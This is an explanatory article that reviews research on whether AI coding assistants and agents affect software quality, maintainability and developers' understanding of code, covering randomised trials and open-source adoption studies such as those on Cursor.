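# Does AI-assisted software development make software worse, harder to maintain and less trusted?

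## What quality, maintenance and trust mean in software, and how studies measure them

AI-assisted software development means writing computer programs with the help of generative AI, which learns from large amounts of existing text and code and produces new code on request. It spread after 2021, when GitHub, which runs the largest platform for storing code, launched Copilot, a tool that suggested the next lines as a programmer typed. By late 2026, the newest tools could edit a whole program from a written request. People who cannot program also use these tools and publish what they build. Researchers disagree about how AI assistance has affected software, partly because "quality" has several meanings and partly because studies measure different things.

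### How code gets from a writer to a user

Programmers keep a project's code and the full history of its changes in a repository. Someone who wants to change the program edits a copy and saves the edits in steps called commits. They then open a pull request, a proposal that the project accept those commits. Automatic tests run on the proposed change, and during review another person reads it and approves it or asks for corrections. After approval, someone merges the change into the project's main code. The team later packages that code as a release, which users install or, for a website, get the next time they load it. An update is a later release. If a merged change turns out badly, the team can revert it by adding a later change that undoes it.

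Many projects skip steps. A person working alone usually merges code without review. In vibe coding, someone builds software by describing it to an AI and reads little or none of the code.

Software still needs work after its release because phones, browsers and the outside code it relies on all change, and attackers find new security flaws. An abandoned project remains available but no longer receives fixes or updates.

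### Completion, chat and coding agents

Borg, Hewett and colleagues (2025) sort AI coding tools into three generations in *Echoes of AI*. Completion tools, such as the first Copilot, predict the rest of a line or function from the code nearby, and the programmer accepts or ignores the suggestion. Chat tools, which spread after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, answer requests written in ordinary language, often with whole functions. Completion and chat tools are assistants because a person still does the programming. A coding agent takes a task, such as a bug report, then plans, edits many files, runs the tests and revises until it reaches a stopping point. It can also open the pull request itself. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Cognition's Devin are agents.

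Each new generation of AI coding tools gives a person more code to judge at one time. Li, Zhang and Hassan (2025), in *The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0*, put the unit of work at a few words or lines for completion, functions or files for chat, and whole features for agents. They describe the main risk as growing too, from a minor distraction with completion to invented code with chat and unintended changes across a project with agents.

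Nobody has measured how much of the world's released code AI writes. The available figures count different things:

- At Google, AI generated 75% of new code as of April 2026, subject to engineers' approval, up from 50% the previous autumn, as EconoTimes reported in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).
- On GitHub, agents drafted more than 40% of the pull requests that people and agents opened in September 2026, about 110 million of them, against 17% in March. Rojas (2026), in *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests*, explains that the company counts proposals, not lines of code, and only agents that it can detect.
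- On public GitHub alone, 32.5% of sampled pull requests carried an agent's mark in late September 2026, by the count of an outside tracker, Amplifying's *Agent Trends*.
- In a million repositories of critical open-source software, meaning code that anyone may read and reuse, agents co-wrote 10% of pull requests in May 2026, up from 2% in October 2025, according to AI World's *AI agents are increasingly writing open source software code* (2026).

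The GitHub figures probably understate AI's involvement, since accepting a completion or pasting from a chat leaves no record. They may overstate how much AI-written code is released, because they include proposals that nobody merged.

### Quality that users meet and quality they never see

Product quality is how well released software works for its users, meaning whether it does its job, stays available and is safe. Code quality is a property of the source code, which users never see. Either can be good while the other is poor. For example, a program can run perfectly even though its code is muddled.

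Maintainability is the part of code quality that matters most over time. The international standard ISO 25010, in the 2011 edition that Borg and colleagues use, defines it as the "degree of effectiveness and efficiency" with which people can modify a product or system to improve it, correct it, or adapt it to changes in its environment and requirements. The standard divides maintainability into modularity, reusability, analysability, modifiability and testability. Borg and colleagues add the practical test that someone other than the original author should find the code easy to understand and change.

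Suppose an online bookshop charges 20% sales tax, and its code calculates the tax separately for the checkout, the invoice and the refunds page. Every customer pays the right amount and every test passes. A year later the government cuts the tax on books to 5%. A programmer who did not write the code corrects the checkout and the invoice but misses the refunds page, where the code multiplies the price by 1.2 with no explanation. A customer who paid 105 for a book priced at 100 now gets 120 back. If the original author had put the tax calculation in one place, the programmer would have had to change only one line.

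The three copies are technical debt. The standard definition, which Borg and colleagues quote from Avgeriou and colleagues, covers design or implementation choices that are "expedient in the short term" but can make later changes "more costly or impossible". Those later difficulties may never arise. If the tax never changes, the copies cause the bookshop no extra work, and an app that its owner drops after a month may carry a great deal of debt without causing anyone a problem. Debt therefore matters most in software that people keep using.

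AI tools do produce this kind of code. In May 2026, da Mota (2026, *Comparing the Quality of Code Generated by Vibe Coding Tools*) gave three such tools the same prompt for a wildlife-spotting app, three times each. An automatic checker flagged 390 problems in the apps from one tool, Lovable, and 204 of them were calls to functions that their makers had marked as obsolete. Such calls generally work until the maker removes the function, and then somebody has to replace the calls. Da Mota thinks the likely cause is that AI models learn from years of old code in which those functions were still current.

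Trust is harder to define than either kind of quality. Reviewers trust code when they approve a change after a light reading, and users trust a product when they install it, pay for it or give it their data. Researchers can ask people how much they trust code from a given source, or observe what they do with it. These methods can give different results. For example, developers commonly say in surveys that they distrust AI code, yet many of them merge it.

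### What the measures count, and how well they predict defects

Few researchers can follow a program for years to see what goes wrong, so most use indirect measures computed from the code or its history.

Static analysis warnings are possible faults that a program flags by inspecting code without running it. SonarQube, one of the most common such programs, sorts them into bugs, security vulnerabilities and code smells, its name for patterns that make code harder to read or change. In the largest test among these sources, warnings predicted real faults poorly. Lenarduzzi, Saarimäki and Taibi (2019), in *Some SonarQube Issues have a Significant but Small Effect on Faults*, ran SonarQube on snapshots of 33 Java projects from the Apache Software Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software. They then traced bug fixes back to the changes that had introduced the faults, some 27,000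 in all. Classes (the units of Java code) with warnings were no more prone to faults than classes without them, and programmers changed them only slightly more often. However, the paper also cites an estimate from one industrial project that removing the flagged problems would have avoided 20% of faults. A rise in warnings is therefore a reason to look closer at a codebase, but it is not by itself evidence that users will meet more bugs.

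Code complexity is a measure of how hard the branches and nesting of code are to follow. The most widely used version, McCabe's cyclomatic complexity, counts the independent paths through a piece of code. A function with no branches scores 1, and each simple "if" adds 1. Complexity is correlated with bugs. *Defect Prediction with Content-based Features* (2024) describes a study of a large telecommunications system in which 16 complexity measures from one release predicted faults in the next with almost 80% accuracy.

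Long code has more branches and more faults, so complexity and faults can rise together because of size alone. The standard remedy is partial correlation, which measures how far complexity and faults move together after removing the part that code size explains. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes research in which most of a standard set of measures for object-oriented code lost their link to faults after size was controlled for in this way. In a survey of 72 prediction studies, ranking modules by their number of lines matched or beat most of the sophisticated models. If a project's complexity rises only in step with its length, the complexity score adds little to the line count.

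Duplication is the share of code that repeats code elsewhere in the project, like the bookshop's tax calculation. SonarQube's scale treats duplicated blocks as a flaw that takes up developers' time, not as a probable failure in the running program. That seems right, because copies do no harm until somebody has to change them. Duplication is therefore a better guide to how much work future changes will take than to present bugs, and whether it predicts defects is unsettled.

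Of the measures available before software fails, churn, the rewriting of code soon after it was added, has the strongest record of predicting defects. Nagappan and Ball showed in 2005 that churn, measured relative to a component's size and the time over which it changed, predicted how many defects a system had. *Qualities of Quality* (2021), a review of reviews, reports a finding that churn, the age of code and the size of changes predicted bugs after release better than measures of the code itself. That research predates AI tools and generally counted all changed lines, not just early rewrites. A programmer who has an agent draft code, discards half of it and asks again will produce churn even if no fault reaches a user.

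A revert needs less interpretation than a forecast of future problems because it records a decision by the people in charge to remove a merged change. But a count of reverts misses faulty changes that teams fix with another patch, and it includes sound changes that teams revert when plans change.

Some companies combine many signs of code quality into one score. CodeScene, a Swedish firm, rates files from 1 to 10 on a scale called CodeHealth, which deducts points for any of more than 25 code smells. *Code Red* (2022), a study of 39 companies' private codebases, found that the lowest-rated code had 15 times as many bugs as healthy code and that developers took 124% longer to finish a task in it. These are by far the largest effects that any of these sources report for a measure of code quality. But they concern CodeScene's own product and compare the best files with the worst, so a small drop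 in the score after a team adopts AI does not necessarily mean many more bugs or much slower work.

### The AIDev dataset

Much of the research on coding agents uses AIDev, a collection of pull requests. Li and colleagues built the first version in June 2025 by searching GitHub for the marks that five agents leave: the user name of Devin's bot, branches (working copies of a project) whose names begin with "codex/", "copilot/" or "cursor/", and the line "Co-Authored-By: Claude". The current version, which Li, Zhang and Hassan (2026) describe in *AIDev*, holds 932,791 pull requests from 116,211 repositories, up to 1 August 2025. For 33,596 of them, all from repositories with more than 100 stars (a rough sign of popularity, since users award them), it also includes the review comments, code changes and history. Researchers usually compare these with about 6,600 pull requests from the first half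 of 2025 that carry no agent's mark.

The collection has three limitations. First, Codex accounts for 21,799 of the 33,596 requests in the popular subset and Claude Code for only 459, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). Amplifying's tracker shows nearly five times as many marked requests from Claude Code as from Codex in late October 2026, and the models behind both have improved a great deal since the data were collected. Second, the "human" comparison group may also contain plenty of AI code, because completion and chat leave no mark. Third, *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review* (2026) points out that the cut-off at 100 stars removes abandoned and single-author repositories. The subset therefore suits a study of review but cannot show whether AI leaves more projects without a maintainer.

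### Worse code, more code, or less checking

AI could put more faulty software in front of users in three separate ways. Its code could be worse line for line. There could simply be more code. Or people could check it less carefully. A rough sum shows how the three combine:

faults that reach users = lines of code × faults per line × share of faults that checking misses

In a hypothetical example, AI doubles the amount of code, the code has 20% fewer faults per line, and reviewers miss 50% of faults instead of 40%. Users then encounter twice as many faults (2 × 0.8 × 50/40 = 2), even though the code has improved per line.

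Counting per line instead of in total can change which tool looks worst, as it does for da Mota's nine wildlife apps. Each row gives the total for one tool's three apps.

| Tool | Lines of code | Warnings | Warnings per 1,000 lines | Estimated repair time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lovable | 17,081 | 390 | 22.8 | 3,771 minutes |
| v0 | 27,583 | 254 | 9.2 | 941 minutes |
| Replit | 48,411 | 463 | 9.6 | 1,688 minutes |

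Lovable has by far the most warnings per line and Replit the most overall. All three tools had the same instructions, so Replit's extra lines didn't meet any additional requirements, and about 60% of them were duplicates. A study that reported only warnings per line would make a tool look better for writing unnecessary code.

The amount of code being produced has clearly grown. Rojas reports that developers and agents merged 1.3 billion pull requests on GitHub in the year to September 2026, up from 402 million two years earlier. The number of new apps has also surged. Li and colleagues found one developer who submitted 164 pull requests through an agent in three days, after submitting 176 in three years without one.

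Code review has changed in different ways in different places. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used differences in when 718 firms adopted AI tools to estimate the tools' effects. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. But in the 2025 AIDev data, people reviewed and merged Codex's pull requests faster than human ones, which led Li and colleagues to question how thorough the reviews were. He and colleagues, cited in *CodeHealth Predicts the Token Cost of Agentic Code Review*, report that automated review has since overtaken human review in open repositories that adopt agents.

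More requests for revision may mean that the code got worse, or that reviewers became stricter because they knew AI had helped write it. An experiment that gives everyone the same task can isolate the quality of the code, but it cannot measure the effects of extra code or reviewer fatigue. A company's count of outages combines the effects of code quality, code volume and reviewer fatigue, and cannot separate them.

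## A controlled experiment on inheriting code written with AI help

Borg and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of the maintainability of AI-assisted code, which they judged by how easily other people could change it. They collected the data between October 2024 and January 2025, before coding agents were in wide use. They registered their plan in advance, which leaves researchers less room to pick whichever analysis gives the most striking result.

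### How the experiment worked

In phase 1, developers added a feature to RecipeFinder, a small recipe website with about 2,500 lines of code, mostly in Java. Some used an AI assistant of their choice, most often GitHub Copilot, ChatGPT or Cursor (a code editor with AI built in), and the others used none. In phase 2, each new developer was randomly assigned a solution written either with or without AI, and added another feature to it without using AI.

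The researchers advertised on social media, including YouTube, where one of them runs a channel for programmers, and 449 people signed up. About 92% were professional developers, and the median age was in the forties. For phase 1, the researchers put 118 people who regularly used AI assistants and liked them into the AI group, and picked 106 of the rest at random to work unaided. They kept the other 225 for phase 2. Across both phases, 151 people finished, meaning their code passed the project's tests. Phase 1 produced 39 AI-assisted solutions and 37 unaided ones. Of the 75 people who finished phase 2, 40 had inherited AI-assisted code and 35 had inherited unaided code.

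The median time to finish the phase 1 task was 30.7% shorter for AI users than for the unaided group. For habitual AI users, the estimated reduction was more than half. Borg and colleagues treat these figures as observational because the two groups differed in more than their tools.

In phase 2 they measured how long the task took, test coverage (the share of the code's lines that its automatic tests run), how productive the developers felt according to a ten-item questionnaire, and CodeHealth, CodeScene's 1-to-10 score for how free a file is of code smells. A project's CodeHealth score is the average over its files, weighted by file length. Because RecipeFinder was so small, Borg and colleagues tightened two of the rules to make the score more sensitive. For instance, a function broke the complexity rule at a cyclomatic complexity of 4 instead of the usual 9.

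### What happened to the developers who inherited the code

| Phase 2 result | Inherited AI-assisted code | Inherited unaided code | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 136 minutes | 173 minutes | 0.56 |
| Mean CodeHealth (1 to 10) | 8.49 | 8.44 | 0.24 |
| Median test coverage | 70% | 70% | 0.49 |
| Mean perceived productivity (1 to 5) | 3.95 | 4.06 | 0.37 |

None of the gaps is statistically significant. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large by chance if AI help made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Individual times ran from under half an hour to 13 hours, so chance could easily produce the 37-minute gap between the two median times.

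Borg and colleagues also ran a Bayesian analysis, which gives probabilities instead of a yes-or-no verdict. The analyst starts with a prior, a range of effects that seem plausible before seeing the data, then shifts that range towards the effects that best fit the data. Borg and colleagues repeated the analysis with a neutral prior, one favourable to AI and one sceptical of it, to see whether the answer came from the data or from the choice of prior. If the answer changes a lot between priors, the data are too thin to settle the matter.

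The estimated effect on completion time depended heavily on the prior. With the neutral prior, there was a 76% probability that developers worked faster on code that a habitual AI user had written with AI help. The best estimate was a 12.6% time saving, but the plausible range ran from 45% faster to 33% slower. With the sceptical prior, the probability of any saving fell below 40%.

The CodeHealth result was steadier, changing little with the choice of prior. Code started by a habitual AI user ended phase 2 about 0.10 points higher, with a plausible range of 0.02 to 0.19. The effect is probably real but tiny on a ten-point scale. The first developer's Java skill mattered more, with an advanced programmer's code ending phase 2 about 0.16 points above a beginner's.

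The averages were similar, but some kinds of flaw were more common in one group than the other. Among developers who inherited AI-assisted code, 55% made an already complicated function worse, compared with 31% of those who inherited unaided code, and 18% wrote a new, overly complicated set of conditions, compared with 3%. Those who inherited unaided code were more likely to pass plain numbers and text values between functions (26% against 8%), which CodeHealth also counts as a smell.

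### What "no significant difference" rules out

Borg and colleagues planned for at least 128 people in phase 2 but had 75. With 75, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.66 standard deviations, which would put the typical member of one group ahead of roughly three-quarters of the other. The chance was 57% for a difference of 0.5 standard deviations and only 17% for a small difference of 0.2. Borg and colleagues say their results are evidence against large effects but do not show that there was no effect.

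The 95% confidence interval ran from 90 minutes faster to 38 minutes slower for the developers who inherited AI-assisted code. The other group's median was 173 minutes, so the data are consistent with a slowdown of about a fifth, which a company would notice in its budget. A doubling of the time is very unlikely.

The smallest CodeHealth gap that the experiment could reliably detect works out at about 0.12 points. The score is an average over about 50 files, and the typical phase 2 developer changed four. If four files of average size each lost a whole point, the project's score would fall by only 0.08, too little for the experiment to detect reliably.

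An average per file also doesn't measure how much code was added. Four AI users in phase 1 added more than 2,000 lines each, while nobody in the unaided group added more than 660. The median was lower for AI users, though, at 123 added lines against 166. The largest solution, with 10,788 added lines, had the second-best CodeHealth score in phase 1. About 90% of those lines were comments, tests and a styling library. Borg and colleagues worry more about bloated codebases than about poor code in any one file, and other researchers have found that the overall complexity of open-source projects rose after they adopted Cursor.

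A further weakness is that people in phase 1 used AI or not according to their preferences. Random assignment made the two sets of phase 2 developers comparable, but the code they inherited came from different kinds of people, so differences in that code may not be due to the tools alone. Borg and colleagues reply that people who have to work against their habits tend to break the rules. In a pilot for a similar experiment, reported in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026), 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway. Borg and colleagues also adjusted their Bayesian analysis for Java skill and AI experience. The AI group had more Java beginners, so the raw comparison probably favoured the unaided code, if it favoured either. No adjustment covers traits that nobody measured, such as patience or pride in tidy code.

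About two-thirds of the people in each group dropped out. Because the results include only those who finished, the comparison would be distorted if developers gave up more often on bad code. Borg and colleagues checked the 24 phase 1 solutions that nobody managed to extend and found an average CodeHealth of 8.32, against 8.35 for the rest. The similar scores make it less likely that code smells caused people to quit, but size may have played a part, since the 24 included the second-largest AI-assisted solution, with 3,094 added lines. The experiment also passed on only code that worked, so the results don't show how hard it would have been to extend AI-assisted solutions that failed the tests.

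The task was small. Several participants complained that phase 2 was trivial, and one thought the code changes had taken less than five minutes. Borg and colleagues respond that RecipeFinder was about as large a program as volunteers could learn in the time available, and that most participants agreed the tasks resembled their usual work. They accept that a single handover shows only short-term effects. Poor structure has far more time to cause problems in a program that dozens of people change over several years.

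Markus Borg, the first author, works for CodeScene, which sells CodeHealth, and three co-authors work for Equal Experts, a consultancy that offers AI-assisted development. They declare that no commercial interest compromised the study, and they have published the data and analysis scripts. The two companies' interests also differ, since a company that sells code checks would gain from evidence that AI makes code worse. The results for time, test coverage and perceived productivity do not depend on CodeHealth, and they also showed no clear difference.

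The experiment gives fairly good evidence that, in late 2024, developers who liked AI assistants did not leave code that was much harder for the next person to work on. It provides little evidence about coding agents, because nobody in phase 1 used an agent to do the whole task.

### Cognitive debt

Everyone in phase 2 was new to the code they had to change. In many projects, the person who fixes a feature also built it and has the advantage of remembering how it works. AI help might remove this advantage, a risk that Borg and colleagues call cognitive debt. They take the term from a 2025 experiment by Kosmyna and colleagues, in which people who had written essays with ChatGPT remembered fewer details of their own work. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026), in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, define cognitive debt for an individual as understanding a program too poorly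 to do a particular task on it. Unlike technical debt, it is a property of the people responsible for the code, so a team can have it even when the code is clean.

Oertel and colleagues tested the idea with 35 students, academics and professional developers. Each person wrote one short piece of Java by hand, produced another with an AI chatbot, and read only the description of a third. The participants did not know that a test of understanding would follow. The researchers then planted four faults in each piece the participants had produced and five in the one they had only read about, and asked them to find the faults without help.

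| | Written by hand | Produced with AI | Never seen before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time to produce the code | 24 min 41 s | 14 min 31 s | – |
| Planted faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |

AI saved people about ten minutes of programming and added half a minute of searching for faults. But they missed one fault in five in the AI-assisted code, compared with about one in nine in code they wrote themselves. They still did much better on AI-assisted code than on code they had never seen, so they had learned something from prompting and checking.

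The gap between handwritten and AI-assisted code is only just statistically significant (p = 0.043), and part of it arises because participants remembered their handwritten code better. They said they had remembered the original code for 59% of the faults they found in handwritten code, against 34% in AI-assisted code. The pieces of code were tiny, and Oertel and colleagues expect the problem to be worse in larger systems, though they did not test any. Ten participants admitted checking the AI's code only superficially. "That's a problem for my future self," said one, who had stopped once the tests passed.

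With coding agents, the loss of understanding looks larger. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to tic-tac-toe. Half worked with an agent that edited the code directly. The other half had a chatbot that gave only general snippets of up to five lines, so they wrote most of the code themselves. The agent users finished faster and met more of the requirements, but they did far worse on 12 questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. Among agent users, those who approved the changes file by file scored highest, averaging 78%, but they still scored below the chatbot group's average.

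Balepur and colleagues then asked everyone to extend the game, with only the restricted chatbot to help. This is the closest any of these experiments comes to a maintenance task. The agent users did slightly better overall because they started from more complete code, which roughly offset their weaker understanding of it. Among people whose first versions were equally good, the agent users did worse.

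Other experiments suggest that the loss happens while people are working with the AI. In Bergh's *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT scored 89% on programming tasks, against 69% for those who did not, but recalled less immediately afterwards (41% against 53%). Both groups forgot at about the same rate over the next 48 hours. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar pattern when 52 developers, more than half with at least seven years' experience, learned an unfamiliar Python library. Those with an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, against 67% for the others, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors. Developers without AI ran into more errors during the task and had to fix them alone, which Shen and Tamkin think is how they learned. The AI group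 was not significantly faster overall. Anthropic, which sells a coding agent, sponsored the research, so the result goes against its commercial interest.

Some smaller experiments found no loss of understanding. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an unfamiliar program of about 3,800 lines. With Copilot, the students worked faster and passed more tests, and they understood the program about as well as without it. However, everyone worked without Copilot first, so they had already spent half an hour in the same code before using it, and that practice could have masked a loss.

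### Asking for explanations

How people used the AI made a large difference to how much they understood. Shen and Tamkin sorted their AI users by watching screen recordings. The four who left all the coding to the assistant were the quickest, at 19.5 minutes, and averaged 39% on the quiz. The seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and averaged 65%. Two people who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. In the experiment by Balepur and colleagues, students who pasted the task description into the prompt understood less than those who translated it into technical terms (65% against 74%). Qiao and colleagues found that the students with the best understanding returned 4.7 times as often as the others to look at code they had just written.

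These are correlations within small groups, and better programmers may already work this way. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which the researchers decided who had to engage with the code. *Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (2026) describes two groups of beginners who had the same AI model and the same task, but only one group had to explain the AI's code as they built the program. The two groups' programs worked equally well. In a later repair task, the group that had explained the code had a success rate 38 percentage points higher and failed about half as often.

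It is unknown whether this would work for professionals. According to *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), no study has traced which practices prevent cognitive debt outside the classroom.

It is also unclear how much weak understanding will matter when AI can do the repairs. Oertel and colleagues, Balepur and colleagues, and Shen and Tamkin all took away the AI tool, or replaced it with a weaker one, before testing what people understood. A developer in late 2026 would normally ask an agent to find a fault, and if the agent succeeds, the developer's weak understanding may not matter. One student in the agent experiment asked what the point of learning was "when the AI can build it out for you". But if the agent fails, the developer has to find the fault while knowing less about the code than someone who had written it by hand.

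Tavantzis and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era*, gathered accounts from practitioners and found that cognitive debt can go unnoticed as long as the code works and the tests pass. The practitioners described AI as both a cause of the debt and a way to repair it, since an assistant can explain code that its owners no longer understand. Tavantzis and colleagues recommend that code reviewers ask about the reasoning and assumptions behind a change, because a review that checks only what the code does will miss the problem.

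## Open-source projects before and after they adopted Cursor and coding agents

Borg and colleagues could follow each program through only one handover. Researchers can follow open-source projects for longer, because anyone can download the full history of their code and measure it month by month. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2026) did this for projects that adopted Cursor, mostly between August 2024 and March 2025. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (Agarwal, He and Vasilescu, 2026) did it for projects that began receiving pull requests from coding agents, mostly in the spring and summer of 2025. Both teams worked at Carnegie Mellon University and shared three members. They found a burst of extra code after adoption and a lasting rise in warnings and complexity. Whether these changes mean the code got worse depends on what the teams counted and what they compared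 it with.

### Difference-in-differences

Suppose a group of projects adopts an AI tool, and over the next six months their average number of static analysis warnings rises from 1,000 to 1,560. The tool may not have caused the whole rise, because software tends to grow and warnings grow with it. A researcher therefore compares them with similar projects that did not adopt the tool.

| Invented example | Warnings before | Warnings after | Change |
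|---|---|---|---|
| Projects that adopted the tool | 1,000 | 1,560 | +56% |
| Similar projects that did not | 800 | 960 | +20% |

If the adopters' warnings had also grown by 20%, they would have ended with 1,200. They ended with 1,560, so the estimated effect of the tool is a 30% increase. Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it measures the change within each group and then the difference between those changes. The adopters started with more warnings, but this doesn't distort the estimate because the method compares changes rather than levels.

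The estimate is right only if the adopters' warnings would have grown by 20% without the tool. This is the parallel-trends assumption, and nobody can test it directly. If the adopters were start-ups preparing a big release, for example, their warnings might have grown by 40% anyway, and the tool's true effect would be about 11% (1.56 divided by 1.40).

Researchers can make the assumption more believable by choosing comparison projects, called controls, that were developing in the same way before adoption. They can also check the months before adoption, when the tool cannot have had any effect. If the two groups were already diverging then, something other than the tool was causing the difference.

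He and colleagues did both. They estimated each project's probability of adopting Cursor in a given month from its age, its earlier history and its activity in each of the previous six months, including users, releases, pull requests and comments. They used six separate months because a growing project and a shrinking one can look the same in any single month. For each adopter, they picked the three non-adopters with the closest probability and the same main programming language. Many adopters shared a match, so the 806 adopters had 1,380 controls in total.

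The adopters and controls were not closely matched. At the time of adoption, the adopters averaged 1,057 stars and 1,076 pull requests, against 335 and 266 for the controls, and were about six months younger. He and colleagues consider these gaps acceptable because they are small compared with the variation among projects. Younger and busier projects might still grow faster for reasons that do not show up in six months of activity.

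Because projects adopted Cursor in different months, a project that adopted it in March 2025 could serve as a control for one that had adopted it the previous autumn. He et al. used all the months without Cursor to predict how each adopter would have developed without it, then compared the predictions with what happened.

### What changed after projects adopted Cursor

Cursor can read settings files that tell its AI how to behave in a particular project. He et al. searched GitHub for these files and treated the date a project first added one as its adoption date. They kept projects with at least 10 stars, to exclude homework and toy projects, and followed them until August 2025. Half of the 806 projects had three or fewer contributors. Early adopters used a version of Cursor that could edit several files on request. A fuller agent arrived in November 2024 and became the default in February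 2025, so the results cover a period when Cursor was changing from an assistant into an agent.

In the first month, adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as predicted by the model from He and colleagues, and made 55% more commits. In the second month, commits were still 14.5% above the prediction. After that, neither measure showed a significant gain. Averaged over all months after adoption, lines added per month were up 28.6%, and commits were up a statistically insignificant 2.6%.

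Static analysis warnings and code complexity did not return to their earlier path. After adoption, warnings averaged 30.3% higher than predicted and complexity averaged 41.6% higher. The share of duplicated lines rose by 7%, but this could be due to chance.

Complexity here means cognitive complexity, SonarQube's alternative to the cyclomatic score. It adds extra points for nested branches. A loop scores 1, an "if" inside it scores 2, and another "if" inside that scores 3, for a total of 6. The three would score only 3 if they were written one after another.

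Most of the additional warnings were about tidiness. He and colleagues sorted a sample of 195,010 warnings from the adopters' code by type. New warnings about naming rose from about 12 to 33 per project per month, and those about leftover code, such as unused variables, rose from about 7 to 23. Security warnings rose from 1.8 to 3.8 and logic errors from 7.6 to 9.7. Warnings about outdated functions fell, although these were the most common problem in the apps that da Mota generated with Lovable. The sample is incomplete and has no control group, so it cannot show whether Cursor caused the change in each type.

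### Totals for the whole project

Only the duplication figure is a percentage. The warnings and complexity figures are project totals, so, like da Mota's, they can rise simply because a project has more code.

He and colleagues tried to allow for this by including each project's lines of code in their predictions, along with its age, contributors, new stars and new issues (reports of bugs or requests). In principle, the 41.6% should therefore be the rise beyond what is normal for a project of that size. But project size is hard to adjust for because the tool itself changes it. He and colleagues also say that much of the rise in warnings came from the growth of the code, which would be odd if they had already removed the effect of size.

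The evidence comes from a second model, which predicts each month's warnings and complexity from the previous month's level, the lines added, the size of the codebase and whether the project had adopted Cursor. Size mattered most. A codebase that was 10% larger had about 8% more warnings and 8% more complexity. After allowing for size, the model found that Cursor had no significant effect on warnings but increased complexity by 9%.

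The 9% and the 41.6% are not directly comparable. The second model compares projects that had the same complexity a month earlier, so 9% is the immediate effect, which could build up over several months. He and colleagues do not report the figure that would show how much it builds up. They also do not report how much larger the adopters' codebases became, so readers cannot work out warnings per line.

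He and colleagues conclude that Cursor users may produce no more warnings than other programmers who write code just as fast, but that code written with Cursor is inherently more complex. The conclusion about warnings fits their second model. The one about complexity is plausible, but the 9% also includes any change in the kind of work people did. For example, a team that used Cursor to build an intricate feature it would otherwise have postponed would raise its complexity score even if the AI wrote the feature well.

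### How warnings and complexity slow later work

He and colleagues also examined whether messy code later slows a project down. Simply comparing messy and tidy projects would not settle this, because one event, such as losing the best programmer, can make the code messier and slow the work at the same time.

To get round this, they used the generalised method of moments. It predicts a project's current complexity from its complexity two and three months earlier, and uses only the predicted part to explain how many lines people add the following month. A programmer's departure this month cannot have changed the figures from two months ago. The method assumes that the older figures affect later work only through the current state of the code, and the standard statistical checks showed no problems.

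Projects with more complexity or more warnings added fewer lines the next month, after allowing for size. The coefficients were −0.718 for complexity and −0.588 for warnings. Because the figures are logarithms, a coefficient works as a power:

lines added next month are proportional to complexity^(−0.718)

If complexity doubles, lines added are 39% lower than they would have been (2^(−0.718) ≈ 0.61). If warnings double, they are 33% lower. He and colleagues report drops of 64.5% and 50.3%, which do not follow from their coefficients.

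In this model, adopting Cursor multiplied lines added by about 2.8, with complexity held constant. To cancel that gain, complexity would have to more than quadruple, or warnings would have to rise almost sixfold. Both rose far less than that. A 41.6% rise in complexity would cut the next month's added lines by about 22%, and a 30.3% rise in warnings would cut them by about 14%. These two effects should not be added together, because overly complex functions also trigger warnings.

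Accumulated debt can therefore explain only part of why Cursor's gains vanished after two months, as He and colleagues acknowledge. They suggest that many developers were excited at first, became frustrated when the AI struggled with harder work, and then used it less. In months when someone was still editing Cursor's settings files, projects continued to add more code than predicted. This fits their explanation, but people are also more likely to edit settings when they are busy with the project anyway.

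The model covers both projects that adopted AI tools and projects that didn't, with 14,755 monthly observations in all, so the slowdown is not specific to AI code. AI tools matter because they can make a codebase large and complicated much sooner.

*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed 182 projects from May 2025 to May 2026. When agents wrote a larger share of a project's code in one month, its rate of corrective maintenance (bug fixes, security fixes and reverts) was higher the next month. People did some of the extra repair work.

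### What changed after projects adopted coding agents

Agarwal and colleagues used the AIDev collection to find projects with pull requests from agents, and took the month of each project's first one as its adoption date. They extended the records to November 2025 and required at least 10 stars and 10 agent pull requests. They then split the adopters by whether the project already contained settings files for an AI code editor, such as Cursor, Windsurf or GitHub Copilot. They compared 401 projects that showed no sign of an earlier AI tool to 606 controls, and 117 projects that did to 73 controls.

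| Average change after adopting an agent | No earlier AI tool: coefficient (standard error) | Change | Earlier AI tool: coefficient (standard error) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | 0.309 (0.051)* | +36.3% | 0.030 (0.092) | +3.1% |
| Lines added per month | 0.569 (0.103)* | +76.6% | −0.066 (0.189) | −6.3% |
| Static analysis warnings | 0.163 (0.048)* | +17.7% | 0.174 (0.114) | +19.0% |
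| Code complexity | 0.299 (0.059)* | +34.9% | 0.357 (0.114)* | +42.9% |
| Share of duplicated lines | 0.076 (0.044) | +7.9% | −0.009 (0.056) | −0.9% |
| Share of comment lines | 0.042 (0.028) | +4.3% | 0.201 (0.055)* | +22.3% |

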